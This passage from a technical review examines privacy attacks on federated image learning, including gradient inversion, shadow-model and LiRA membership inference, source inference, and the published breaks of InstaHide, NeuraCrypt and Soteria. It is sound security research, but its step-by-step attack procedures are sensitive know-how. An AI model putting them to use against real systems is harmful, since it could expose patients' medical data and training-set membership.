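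The attack therefore still recovered the photos under light noise but largely failed under heavy noise. At a variance of 0.01, its lead over the best earlier attack was only 1.1 decibels. The scores with noise also somewhat overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because the table reports the best point in each run. Each reconstruction first approached the original and then drifted towards an image that fitted the noise, and an attacker without the original could not tell when to stop.

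Meng and colleagues add the noise without first limiting the size of the update, so these noise levels do not correspond to any particular ε, and their experiments do not test a differential privacy guarantee.

Some defences learn where to add noise. In *Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks for Biomedical Images via Learnable Data Perturbation*, Jiang, Firouzi and Chakrabarty (2025) add noise to a network's internal features while training the client's model to keep a decoder from rebuilding the input. At about 90% classification accuracy, the attacker's mean squared error was at least 12.4% higher than with two earlier defences. A 12.4% increase lowers PSNR by only about half a decibel, which would not change what a viewer could recognise.

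### An attack on clients that use local differential privacy

*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports recovering photos from updates that clients had clipped and noised for local differential privacy, with ε = 10. It notes that in earlier work, an ε of 10 already made models much less accurate.

Their malicious server designs the model so that the updates leak client data. It places extra layers in front of the real model and then proceeds as follows.

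1. One added layer directs each photo in the batch to its own unit, so that dividing that unit's gradients returns a single photo instead of a mixture.
2. An image segmentation program in the added layers cuts out the main subject and drops the background. This makes the gradient smaller, so clipping removes less of the signal.
3. Some units should have a gradient of exactly zero. Whatever the server receives from them is pure noise, so it can measure the noise and filter it out of the picture.
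4. The layers also record summary statistics of each photo in the gradient, and the server uses these to refine the result.

With 16 ImageNet photos in a batch, the recovered images scored 28.5 decibels, while none of the five earlier attacks exceeded about 12. The researchers computed these scores against photos whose background they had already removed, so the scores measure only how well the attack recovers the subject. Quality fell with larger batches and with smaller ε.

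The noise was too weak to provide the stated guarantee, so the experiment doesn't show a formal guarantee failing, as the title suggests. With a clipping length of 10 and an assumed dataset size of 1,000, the researchers' formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.002. If an update averaged the clipped gradients of all 1,000 images, replacing one image could shift it by up to 0.02, which is ten times the noise. The exact condition for the Gaussian mechanism then gives ε ≈ 72 at their δ of 0.01, instead of 10. The updates in the experiment covered only 16 images, so each image had much more influence and the true ε was higher still. Their δ was also far too large, at ten times one over the number of records. The attack is therefore good evidence against trusting an unchecked claim of ε = 10, but it doesn't contradict the rule that a valid guarantee survives any later processing.

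Clients could look for added layers before training, but this would not catch the malicious-server attack in *ARES* (2026), which handles realistically large batches without changing the model's architecture.

### How realistic the attacks are

Concern about gradient inversion has already affected at least one real project. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes two Swedish healthcare providers that used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that gradient inversion, though difficult, might expose patient data from the model weights, and the project was not extended. The regulator has since taken a more favourable view of federated learning, provided that someone assesses the specific risks.

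Large batches are one obstacle for an attacker, because an update averages over all the photos in the batch. In tests by Meng and colleagues without any noise, the PSNR of the rebuilt images fell from 41 decibels for a batch of one photo to 24 for two, 17 for four and 12 for eight. Images that clients share one by one don't get this protection, since each upload corresponds to a single photo.

Some attacks are less affected by large batches. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) builds on the Cocktail Party Attack, which treats the gradient of a fully connected layer as a set of mixtures and separates them, much as software can separate voices in a recording. The team ran this attack on public images to collect about 106,000 pairs of poor reconstructions and originals, then trained a denoiser on the pairs. PSNR was nearly the same for batches of 4 and 256 photos, at about 12 decibels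 without the denoiser and 15 with it. For the largest batches, the denoiser reduced the distance from the originals on DreamSim, a newer score designed to match human judgement, from 0.60 to 0.44. LPIPS got worse, which the team takes as evidence that LPIPS is a poor measure of leakage.

These tests used VGG-16, a 2014 network with unusually large fully connected layers, and one update step per batch. Carletti's team treats the server as honest-but-curious, but Valadi and colleagues don't classify the Cocktail Party Attack as honest-but-curious.

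Local training also makes it harder for an attacker to rebuild images. If a client takes only one step before sending its update, the attacker knows the weights at which the client computed its gradient. But a FedAvg client may take 300 steps between messages. The attacker then sees only the total change, and has to guess which photos the client used at each step and what the weights were in between.

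Researchers have mostly tested clients that take only a few local training steps. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) studied clients that adjust only a small set of weights in a pretrained vision transformer. Each client held 16 CIFAR-10 images and took between two and eight steps. With more steps, one attack based on a generative model kept improving once the researchers gave it extra information about where things lay in the image, and another became only slightly worse. A few local steps are therefore not a reliable defence, but these results do not show what happens with hundreds of steps on hundreds of images. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage accumulated over many rounds among the settings that attacks now cover, so protection within one round may weaken over time.

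Secure aggregation adds up the updates of many clients before the server sees them, which has much the same effect as a very large batch. It is a possible defence that You and colleagues name against their own attack, but it does not rule out every attacker. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) consider a client that sends manipulated updates to reconstruct other clients' images, which they regard as more realistic than a fully compromised server. In some of their tests, standard defences made the reconstructions 10–15% better than no defence.

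The network's design may matter most. Valadi and colleagues gave an honest-but-curious server nearly every advantage, with one photo per update, a single local step and the correct label. They also strengthened the attack by using the averages stored in the client's normalisation layers. During training, these layers update their averages by the rule new = 0.9 · old + 0.1 · current. The server has the old and new values, so it can calculate the statistics of the client's photo exactly, as 10 · new − 9 · old.

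The attack recovered recognisable content from one version of ResNet-18 but not from another that applies the same operations in a different order. Of five modern ImageNet classifiers, only Swin-T gave partly recognisable pictures, while the others gave noise or faint traces of colour. The attack also failed on three object detectors when clients trained them in the usual way. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern. Even without noise, their attack scored only 11 decibels on ResNet-18, compared with 41 on the small convolutional network.

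A failed search does not prove that the information is missing, so Valadi and colleagues added a test that uses the true photo. They moved in a straight line from random noise to the photo and checked at each step whether moving towards the photo reduced the mismatch more than any of ten random moves of the same size. For the three detectors, at least one random move did better at 88% to 97% of the points, so an attacker starting from noise would have almost nothing to guide the search. When the YOLOv8-nano detector instead used fixed normalisation values, which is not how people normally train it, no random move did better at any point, and the attack recovered faint shapes. The test is not proof either way, because a search need not follow a straight line.

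They conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable for modern, well-optimised image models, and say that three earlier reviews also found the attacks much more limited in realistic settings than early demonstrations implied. Most of the team works at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software and so has an interest in this conclusion, but they deliberately designed the experiments to favour the attacker.

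The conclusion also doesn't cover malicious servers or attackers with a learned data prior. Valadi and colleagues leave out learned priors because a server in a privacy-sensitive federation may have no data resembling the clients'. Carletti and colleagues make the opposite assumption and point out that suitable public datasets exist for several tasks. Their assumption is safer at least for chest X-rays, because collections such as CheXpert are available.

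## Experiments: telling who was in the training data

An attacker who cannot reconstruct a patient's scan from what a hospital sends may still be able to tell whether a scan they already have was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed how to do this using only a model's outputs.

### The shadow-model attack

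Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones. A classifier might give the correct label a probability of 99% for a photo from its training set and 80% for a similar new photo. The attacker does not know what this gap looks like in the target model, so they study it in their own models, called shadow models.

1. The attacker collects images like the private ones and trains several shadow models on different parts of the collection, imitating the target's training as closely as possible.
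2. The attacker runs each shadow model on images from its own training set and on others, and records the probabilities it assigns to every class. The attacker knows which images were in the training set, so they can mark each record "in" or "out".
3. From these records, the attacker trains a second classifier to tell "in" from "out", with a separate version for each class of image.
4. To test a candidate photo, the attacker runs it through the target model and gives the resulting probabilities to the second classifier.

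Shokri and colleagues attacked models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 retail purchase records. The attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's models and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. It still reached 90% on Google's when the shadow models were trained on entirely synthetic data. On a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records, its accuracy was above 70%.

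### The likelihood-ratio attack

The shadow-model attack treats all images of a class alike, although some are much easier to classify than others. Any decent model will be confident about a clear picture of a truck, so high confidence is poor evidence that the picture was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which estimates the expected confidence for each image separately.

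1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of similar data, some including the candidate photo and some not.
2. For each model, the attacker takes the probability p given to the photo's correct label and rescales it as φ = log(p / (1 − p)). The rescaled scores roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores of the models that trained on the photo and another to the scores of those that did not.
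4. The attacker computes φ for the target model and divides its probability density under the "in" distribution by its density under the "out" distribution. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker declares the photo a member.

Suppose models that never trained on a photo give its label a typical probability of 0.90 (φ = 2.2), and models that did give 0.99 (φ = 4.6), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in φ for both groups. If the target model gives 0.98 (φ = 3.9), the ratio is about 116, which is strong evidence that it trained on the photo. For an easy photo that gets about 0.98 from both groups, a 0.98 from the target model is not evidence either way.

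The ratio test comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also gives the best test for telling two noised photos apart. LiRA's version only approximates the best attack because it reduces each model to a single score. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that setting the threshold separately for each example greatly improves membership attacks. An "offline" version of LiRA, which needs less computation, uses only models that did not train on the photo and measures how unusually high the target model's score is compared with theirs.

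### Why accuracy near 50% proves little

Suppose a researcher tests an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The attack identifies 10 members with certainty and guesses on the other 1,990 images, getting half of them right. Its accuracy is (10 + 995) / 2,000 = 50.25%. The accuracy of pure guessing would vary by about 1.1 percentage points between such tests, so the score looks like chance. Yet ten people have lost their privacy, because the attacker knows their images were in the training data. Ten images picked at random from the 2,000 would all be members only about 1 time in 1,000.

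Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 92% accuracy on 25,000 photos. They then attacked it with a simple rule that calls a photo a member of the training set if the model's error on it is low. The rule was 60% accurate overall. But among the 1% of photos with the lowest error, where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. It correctly labelled all of the 1% with the highest error as non-members. An attacker could therefore use the rule to identify some non-members, but not to reliably identify members.

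They recommend reporting two rates instead. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. A researcher fixes the false-positive rate at a very low value, such as 0.1%, and reports the true-positive rate. Random guessing would then give a true-positive rate of 0.1%. The low-error rule scored 0%. LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

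False alarms matter so much because there are usually far more non-members than members. Suppose a hospital trained a model on 1,000 patients, and an attacker has scans of those patients and of 99,000 other people. An attack with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40% would be 60% accurate in a balanced test. Among these 100,000 people, it would flag 600 patients and 39,600 others, so only 1.5% of those flagged would be patients. An attack with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be only 55% accurate in a balanced test, but it would flag 100 patients and 99 others.

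Many papers report the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. It has the same flaw as accuracy, because it averages over all false-positive rates, including those too high to be useful. Accuracy is still common too. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) describes one group of defences as cutting attack accuracy to about 50–55%. Without the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, an accuracy in that range could mean either a harmless leak or a serious one.

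### The trained model and the shared images

Shadow-model attacks and LiRA examine a trained model. When clients share altered images, some attackers also have those images, each of which may depend on a single private photo. An attacker with a candidate photo can compare it with the shared images without training any model.

If the client altered its images without randomness, for example by blurring them, the attacker can alter a candidate image in the same way and look for an exact match among the shared images. If the client added noise, the attacker can look for the shared image closest to the candidate. For a CIFAR-10 photo with noise of variance 0.15, the sum of squared differences between the noised copy and the original is about 3,072 × 0.15 ≈ 461, give or take 12. Between the noised copy and another photo that differs from the original by 0.25 per value, the sum is about 653, give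 or take 16. The true match therefore stands out even among tens of thousands of images, unless some of the others are very similar to it.

A membership test on the trained model estimates what someone with only the model could learn. It gives no upper limit on what the server or another client could learn from the shared images, and defences that reduce overfitting do not stop anyone from comparing a candidate image directly with those images. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio between a model's error on new data and its error on training data. This ratio is an easy-to-compute warning sign, but a low value would be reassuring only about the model.

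### FedPix's membership test

Zhao and colleagues ran a shadow-model attack on FedPix, in which clients upload small encoded images for the server to train on. The server trained shadow models on auxiliary data, then trained an attack classifier on their outputs. Across twelve upload sizes on CIFAR-10, the attack was 49–58% accurate, and the classifiers trained on the uploads were 37–65% accurate. The differential privacy methods in the same comparison produced classifiers that were less than 36% accurate.

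The result is weak evidence of privacy. The 58% accuracy at the top of the range is a sign of leakage, since guessing would almost never score that high on 2,000 test images. Even at 49%, the bottom of the range, the attack could still identify some members confidently, as the example with ten members shows, and the team reports no true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. They also used the 2016 attack rather than LiRA. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that near-chance accuracy does not establish that nothing leaks, and that they did not match the differential privacy methods at comparable guarantees.

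More importantly, the attack used only model outputs, not the uploads. The server could run a candidate photo through the encoder and compare the result with the uploads that have the same label. The encoder adds no noise, so if a client used that exact photo, one upload should match the result in all 192 numbers, apart from rounding. The team did not report this test, which would probably identify nearly every member with almost no false alarms. The server could repeat it in each round with the new encoder.

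The exact match requires the same image file. If the server has only a different scan of the same patient, it would have to look for a close match, and nobody has measured how well that works for FedPix.

### FedLGD's curves for distilled data

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested a scheme called FedLGD in *Federated Virtual Learning on Heterogeneous Data with Local-global Distillation*. Each client distils its photos into a small synthetic set, typically 10 or 50 images per class, and trains on that set. The server uses the clients' averaged gradients to make a second synthetic set, which it sends to the clients to make their models more alike.

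The team attacked a FedAvg model trained on the original photos and a FedLGD model trained on distilled, synthetic ones. For each, they plotted the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Guessing would give a diagonal line. The FedLGD curves lay closer to the diagonal than the FedAvg curves, and in places below it, so this attack was less effective against the FedLGD model.

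An attacker can turn a curve below the diagonal into one above it by reversing every answer, yet Huang and colleagues treat a curve below the diagonal as a sign of stronger protection. In their discussion, they compare the overall shape of the curves and give no true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so we can't tell whether the attack could confidently identify a few members.

The test also provides little evidence about sharing distilled images, because clients in FedLGD keep theirs. The team considered sharing them "a dangerous move", even though it withstood the attacks known at the time. Some distillation methods start from real photos, which can leave near-copies in the shared set. FedLGD starts from random noise with the mean and spread of each class. On a set of digit datasets, this gave 86.7% accuracy, compared with 88.5% when the team started from real images.

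### Leakage when clients share only predictions

In federated distillation, each client trains a model on its private data, runs it on a set of public images and sends the server its predictions, but no images or model weights. The server averages the predictions from all the clients, and the clients then train on the averages. "Distillation" here refers to passing knowledge between models and is unrelated to distilled images.

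Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, showed that the server can still test for membership. The server chooses the public images, so it can include the candidate photo among them and see how confident each client's model is about it. To use the offline version of LiRA, it also needs models that did not train on the photo. The team tried two sources. If the clients have similar mixes of classes, the server can use the other clients' answers. Otherwise, it can train copies of the target client's model on that client's answers to the public images, leaving out the candidate. The copies behave much like the original, but tend to be less confident about the private photos that the original trained on.

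The tests used ten clients and three published systems. With CIFAR-10 photos spread fairly evenly among the clients, the attack with copied models found up to 35.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and 19.4% at 0.1%. When the public images came from CIFAR-100 instead, it found 34.6% at 1% but only 10.9% at 0.1%. Uneven data made the attack harder, and with the most skewed split it found only 12.9% of members at 1%, down from 35.8%. On Fashion-MNIST the attack was close to useless, finding 1.9% or less in the same system.

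The tests also show that accuracy can be misleading. One attack on Fashion-MNIST was 59.9% accurate and found 1.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Another, on CIFAR-10, was 58.9% accurate but found 9.7% at the same rate.

Shi and colleagues call this server honest-but-curious because the protocol lets it choose the public images, but adding a suspected private photo to them is a more active step than reading what clients send. A client could refuse to answer for any image in its own training set. The server can get around this by querying slightly altered versions of the photo, and the attack then still identified 4.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

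Training with DP-SGD reduced the attack's success from 15.8% to 2.9% even with very little noise (ε above 10,000), but the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 49%. Such a large ε guarantees almost no privacy, so the drop in attack success shows only that this attack is sensitive to noise. At ε = 231, the attack performed near chance, but the model's accuracy was only 21%.

The server can also estimate what share of a client's data belongs to each class by averaging the client's predictions over a balanced set of public images. This works because a model tends to favour the classes it has seen most often. For a clinic, the estimate could reveal how common a diagnosis is among its patients. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (2026) argues that a server can also infer the clients' private models from the predictions they share.

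### Attacks that use several rounds

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the server and the other clients see many versions of the model as it trains, which gives them more information than someone who gets only the finished model. These insiders can track the model's error on a candidate photo, which usually falls further if the photo is in the training data.

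*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran seven attacks of this type on ten clients training a CIFAR-100 classifier for up to 100 rounds. Without a defence, the attacks had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.89 and identified 2.2% to 12.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

They then had two of the ten clients use a defence. One defence was Mixup, which trains on mixed images like those that some schemes share. It lowered the AUC of one attack from 0.72 to 0.51, which is almost chance. But the same attack now found 13.6% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, up from 4.9% without the defence. The AUC can still be near 0.5 if the attack ranks some members at the very top and enough others below the non-members. With another defence, HAMP, the same attack had an AUC of 0.73 but found only 0.03% of members. Comparing the two defences by AUC would therefore make Mixup look better, although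 this attack found far more members with Mixup than with HAMP.

In the team's own defence, groups of clients cooperate to limit how often each photo enters training and to add noise that cancels out in the group's total. With two clients cooperating, the seven attacks had an average AUC of 0.52 and found 1.6% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. This was the best average result in the comparison, but the attacks still found about 16 times as many members as guessing would.

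An attacker can sometimes tell whether a person's data was used in training without having the exact training images. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) tested this on handwritten characters from many writers, giving the attacker only other samples from each person. One of the attacks tracks the model's error on those samples over the training rounds. The attacks reached an F1 score (which combines missed people and false alarms) of up to 0.8 out of 1 when the attacker already knew, for as few as five people, whether their data had been used. Federated training exposed the writers about as much as pooling all the data in one place would have.

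### Finding the client that held a record

Knowing that someone's scan was in a federation of twenty hospitals reveals less than knowing which hospital supplied it, particularly if one of them is a psychiatric or cancer clinic. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Hu and Salcic, 2021) calls trying to identify the source a source inference attack.

The server computes the error of each client's model on the record and picks the client with the lowest:

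source = argmin over k of ℓ(f_k(x), y),

where f_k is client k's model, x the image and y its label. Hu and Salcic justify the rule with Bayes' theorem. If every client is equally likely to hold the record beforehand, the one whose model has the smallest error on it is the most likely owner afterwards. The server can do all this without departing from the protocol, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Source Inference Attacks*, emphasise in their extended study.

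The derivation assumes that exactly one client trained on the record, so a membership test must come first. *FinP* (2025) describes the whole attack as those two stages in sequence. It also links the risk to non-IID data, since each client's model overfits its own local data. In *Who Owns This Sample* (2025), which studies networks trained on graphs, the attacker instead compares the record with the gradients that each client uploads.

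Secure aggregation should block the lowest-error rule by hiding individual models, but it doesn't protect shared images. In FedPix, matching a candidate photo to an upload would also show which client sent the upload, unless clients upload through a relay that hides their identities.

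## Cases: schemes published as private and later attacked

Zhao and colleagues attacked FedPix themselves and published both the favourable and unfavourable results. Outsiders found weaknesses in some other schemes after publication. Four such disputes concern two image-encoding methods (InstaHide and NeuraCrypt), a defence for model updates (Soteria), and the claim that distilled datasets protect the original data.

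A successful attack proves that a particular claim was wrong, but it doesn't show how often such schemes fail, because researchers choose what to attack and tend to prefer prominent schemes with public code or an open challenge. A scheme with no known break may be sound, or nobody may have tried to break it.

### What InstaHide's designers claimed

*InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for hospitals and other clients to encode images before training on them. It started from Mixup, which trains models on weighted averages of images, and first showed that mixing alone hides little. Suppose a client mixes a private photo with three images from a public collection of N images. If pixel values are centred on zero, the inner product of two unrelated images (the sum of the products of their corresponding values) is close to zero, while the inner product of a mixture and any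 of its ingredients is clearly positive. An attacker can therefore test the public images one at a time, instead of searching about N³ combinations, and subtract the matches to recover the private photo.

InstaHide adds random sign flips to prevent this. In the version the team considered more secure, a client encodes a photo in four steps.

1. It rescales the pixel values so that they are centred on zero.
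2. It picks another of its own photos and several random patches of public images, and takes a weighted average of them all. The weights are random and add up to 1. The total number of images is called k, so k = 6 means two private photos and four public patches.
3. For every value in the average, it tosses a coin and reverses the sign if the coin lands heads.
4. It mixes the labels of the two private photos with the same weights.

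The client encodes its data again with new random choices in every pass. The encodings look like random pixels to a person, but models learn from them quite well. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 90% with k = 6, compared with 94.8% without encoding and 72% for an earlier result with DP-SGD.

The evidence for privacy was an estimate of the computation an attack would need and some failed attacks. With ten million public images and k = 4, an attacker who tried every pair of public images would face about 10¹⁴ combinations. A theorem suggested that much faster methods are unlikely, but it applied to worst-case lists of numbers, not photographs. In the experiments, a neural network trained to restore flipped signs corrected only about half of them. A search through 10,000 public images placed a correct one among its top 100 candidates only about 5% of the time, barely more than the 4% expected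 by chance. The team also released 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, made with k = 6, and challenged others to recover the images.

### How the attack recovered the photos

Carlini and colleagues solved the challenge in the same paper that contains their impossibility theorems for instance encoding. Their attack has three stages.

The first stage removes the sign flips by taking absolute values. If the mixed image has the value 0.3 at some position, the encoding has either 0.3 or −0.3 there, and the absolute value is 0.3 either way. The sign in the encoding comes from a coin toss independent of the photos, so discarding it loses no information. The flips therefore hide only whether each value of the mixed image was above or below zero. The InstaHide paper itself notes that flipping signs at random amounts to keeping only the absolute values.

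In the second stage, the attackers worked out which encodings share a private photo. They trained a neural network to do this, using encodings they had made from public images. It was right 91% of the time, but each private photo appears in about 100 of the 5,000 encodings, so any one encoding shares a photo with only about 200 others. If the network's error rate were the same for matching and non-matching pairs, it would produce about 430 false matches and 180 true ones for each encoding.

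The attackers therefore grew groups of encodings rather than relying on single comparisons, each time adding the encoding with the highest total similarity to all the current members. A second network, which compared an encoding with four members of a group at once, was 96% accurate. An assignment algorithm then linked every encoding to exactly two photos, and every photo to the same number of encodings, because InstaHide always pairs photos that way.

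The third stage solves for the pixel values. Consider one position in the image, and let x₁ to x₁₀₀ be the unknown values of the 100 photos there. An encoding of photos i and j has a value e at that position such that

|e| = |λ₁xᵢ + λ₂xⱼ + r|,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the mixing weights and r is the contribution of the public images. The attacker can read the weights from the mixed label, since "0.4 cat, 0.2 truck" gives both. (If both photos show cats, the label gives only the sum, and the attackers split it equally.) This leaves 5,000 equations for 100 unknowns at each position. The attackers started from a guess and adjusted it to make the sum of all the r² as small as possible, each time using the smaller of the two values of r that fit the equation.

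The attack recovered all 100 photos, and most looked nearly identical to the originals. On the leaderboard of the *InstaHide Challenge* (2020), two versions of the attack have average structural similarity (SSIM) scores of 0.79 and 0.90 against the closer of the two private photos in each encoding. The attack took about two hours on a graphics processor (GPU) and two on an ordinary processor, after ten GPU hours of training the similarity network.

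### Why InstaHide's security settings did not help

Carlini and colleagues found that their attack improved as k grew, although the InstaHide team had expected larger values of k to make the scheme harder to break. They state that the attack would still succeed with k above 100. In the equations above, the public images appear only in r. The more of them a client mixes in, the more their sum resembles random noise, which largely cancels out over many equations.

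The grouping stage would fail if the client made only one encoding per photo, so they designed another attack for that case. They trained a network to restore the signs, then repeatedly subtracted the public image most similar to what remained. With k = 4, this found all three mixing images for 69 of 100 encodings and left a nearly perfect copy of the private photo when it succeeded. But the attack required the exact collection of 9,900 images that the client had used for mixing. The InstaHide team had not released that collection, so this attack could not have solved their challenge.

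A separate attack exploited a flaw in the challenge code, which made its random choices with an ordinary random number generator. Anyone who works out such a generator's internal state can predict its later outputs. The attack took 120 processor hours, and the recovered images had an SSIM of 0.98. A secure generator would stop this attack but not the main one.

### The InstaHide team's reply

Huang and colleagues replied that the main attack's running time grows with the cube of the dataset size, so the attack might not be feasible for large datasets. They also argued that the challenge represented an "ambitious form of security", because it gave the attacker the encodings themselves. In ordinary federated learning, the server receives only gradients computed from the encodings.

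Sanjeev Arora, InstaHide's senior author, replied that the scheme "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA", a standard encryption method. In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, Carlini (2020) pointed out that this limit on the claim appeared only after the attack. He also objected that the InstaHide paper never defined privacy, so nobody could refute its claim except by solving the challenge. In response to the argument that the attack was not cost-effective, he estimated that it cost under $20 in rented computing. According to the InstaHide team, the prize committee knew about the attack when it made the award.

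The reply helps schemes in which clients send only gradients, but not those in which they share images. The InstaHide paper itself suggests that clients with little computing power could send their encodings to the server, which could then combine them to deal with non-IID data. The server would then have the encodings, which are exactly what the challenge gave the attackers.

### InstaHide inside federated learning

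All four InstaHide designers later helped test it in the gradient-only setting. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 and attacked 50 of the photos. The attacker used gradient inversion to recover the encodings, then decoded them as Carlini's team had done. To make the test harder for InstaHide, the researchers told the attacker which photos were in each encoding and with what weights. They tested the weaker version of InstaHide, which mixes in only private photos.

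The table shows average LPIPS scores. A higher score means the recovered photo is less like the original. Gradient pruning, another defence, sets the smallest 90% of the gradient's values to zero.

| Defence | Model accuracy | LPIPS, one photo per batch | LPIPS, 32 photos per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Mixing four photos | 92.3% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Gradient pruning | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
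| InstaHide, k = 4 | 90.0% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| InstaHide and pruning | 86.1% | 0.60 | 0.73 |

InstaHide protected the photos much better than mixing alone, although some of their structure remained vaguely visible even with 32 photos per batch. With pruning as well, the photos became almost unrecognisable, and accuracy fell by about seven points. The team gave the attacker unrealistically good information, but the attack's only data prior was a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, so the result is not evidence about attackers with a diffusion model.

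The team also estimated the GPU time needed to attack a client without the extra information. Without a defence, recovering one photo would take a quarter of an hour. The attack on InstaHide recovers the whole dataset at once, and would take about 930 hours for 5,000 photos, or about 11 minutes per photo, and over four million hours for 500,000 photos. Nearly all of the four million hours come from the grouping stage, whose running time grows with the square of the number of encodings, so a faster grouping method would reduce the estimate sharply. If the client uploaded the encodings themselves, the attacker could skip the gradient inversion, and the same formula would give about 430 hours for 5,000 photos.

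### NeuraCrypt: a secret random network

*NeuraCrypt* (2021) describes a method that would let hospitals publish whole datasets in encoded form. Each hospital cuts its scans into square patches and passes each patch through a neural network with random weights, which it keeps secret as its own key. It then adds a random vector that depends on the patch's position, applies one more layer and shuffles the patches differently for each scan.

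The designers claimed the scheme was both useful and private. On two large collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, classifiers trained on encoded scans performed competitively with ordinary classifiers, and combining data from several hospitals still improved them even though the hospitals used different keys. The designers also tested attacks, but cautioned that such tests cannot prove privacy and that better attacks might succeed. To find out, they released a challenge in which the attacker receives a set of original scans and their encodings in random order, and must match them up. Random matching gets one pair right on average, however large the set is.

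Two months later, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, matched all 14,643 scans correctly. Their attack started from a weak clue and took less than six hours on one machine.

1. The attackers made many random encoders of their own and trained a pair of networks to judge whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. The networks used only summary statistics of the values, such as their mean and spread, and were up to 80% accurate on balanced tests.
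2. They compared whole images by finding the best pairing between the patches of a scan and those of an encoding. This was more than 95% accurate, but with thousands of wrong candidates for each scan, it produced a first matching with only a small percentage of correct pairs.
3. They then undid the shuffling. The encoder adds the same vector to every patch from a given position, so encoded patches from the same position resemble one another across all the scans.
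4. With the patches in order, the comparisons became much more accurate. Repeating steps 3 and 4 solved the challenge.
5. They also trained a copy of the secret network on the matched pairs. Each pair supplies about half a million numbers and the network has about 30 million weights, so about 60 pairs are enough to determine it.

Deeper encoders did not help. On 10,000 ImageNet photos, the attack was 100% successful with 2, 7 and 15 layers.

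The impossibility theorems for instance encoding assume that the attacker can run the encoder. A secret key is supposed to prevent this, but here the attackers recovered the key from the data, so they could encode any photo and look for a match in the published set.

Carlini and colleagues did not test the claim about usefulness, so their attack does not refute it. The attack also didn't rebuild scans from encodings alone. The attackers had every original scan, and they did not test the attack with only a few of the originals or with a different scan of the same patient. Even so, matching encodings to scans is a serious failure for medical data, because someone who already has a patient's scan could find its encoding and learn whatever the hospital published with it, such as a diagnosis.

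The same group's next scheme, Syfer, came out in 2022. It combines random layers with trained ones and measures privacy by how many guesses an attacker needs to re-identify an image.

### Soteria: a certified bound against one attacker

Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective*, proposed a defence for model updates that became known as Soteria. They traced the leak to the fully connected layers near the end of an image network, because the gradient of such a layer contains its input, the representation that earlier layers computed from the photo. When each client held only two classes of CIFAR-10 photos and trained on them once in batches of 32, the representations inferred from the updates had a correlation of 0.98 or more with the true ones. After ten passes, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82.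 With IID data it was below 0.5 even after a single pass, because representations of different classes overlapped in the update. Non-IID data, the main reason for sharing images, therefore also makes updates leak more.

Soteria sets some entries of r to zero when the client computes the gradient of one chosen layer. It picks the entries whose removal should most disturb a reconstruction of the photo. The gradients of all other layers are unchanged, which helps preserve accuracy.

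The certified guarantee is a lower bound on the reconstruction error. If f is the part of the network that computes r from the photo X, and r′ is the altered representation, then

‖X − X′‖ ≥ ‖r − r′‖ / ‖∇f‖,

where ∇f measures how strongly r responds to changes in the photo. X′ is the photo that the attacker gets by running f backwards on r′, so the bound applies to an attacker who treats the altered representation as genuine. It doesn't cover one who ignores the zeros, guesses the missing entries or uses other parts of the update. It also assumes that f has an exact inverse, which is impossible if r contains fewer numbers than the photo.

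In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Soteria increased the reconstruction error of two gradient inversion attacks by up to 160 times compared with other defences, without loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues also ran the 2019 attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients, on the gradients of the convolutional layers alone, and it failed. They concluded that the representation was the essential cause of leakage and that a defence could therefore leave the convolutional layers unchanged.

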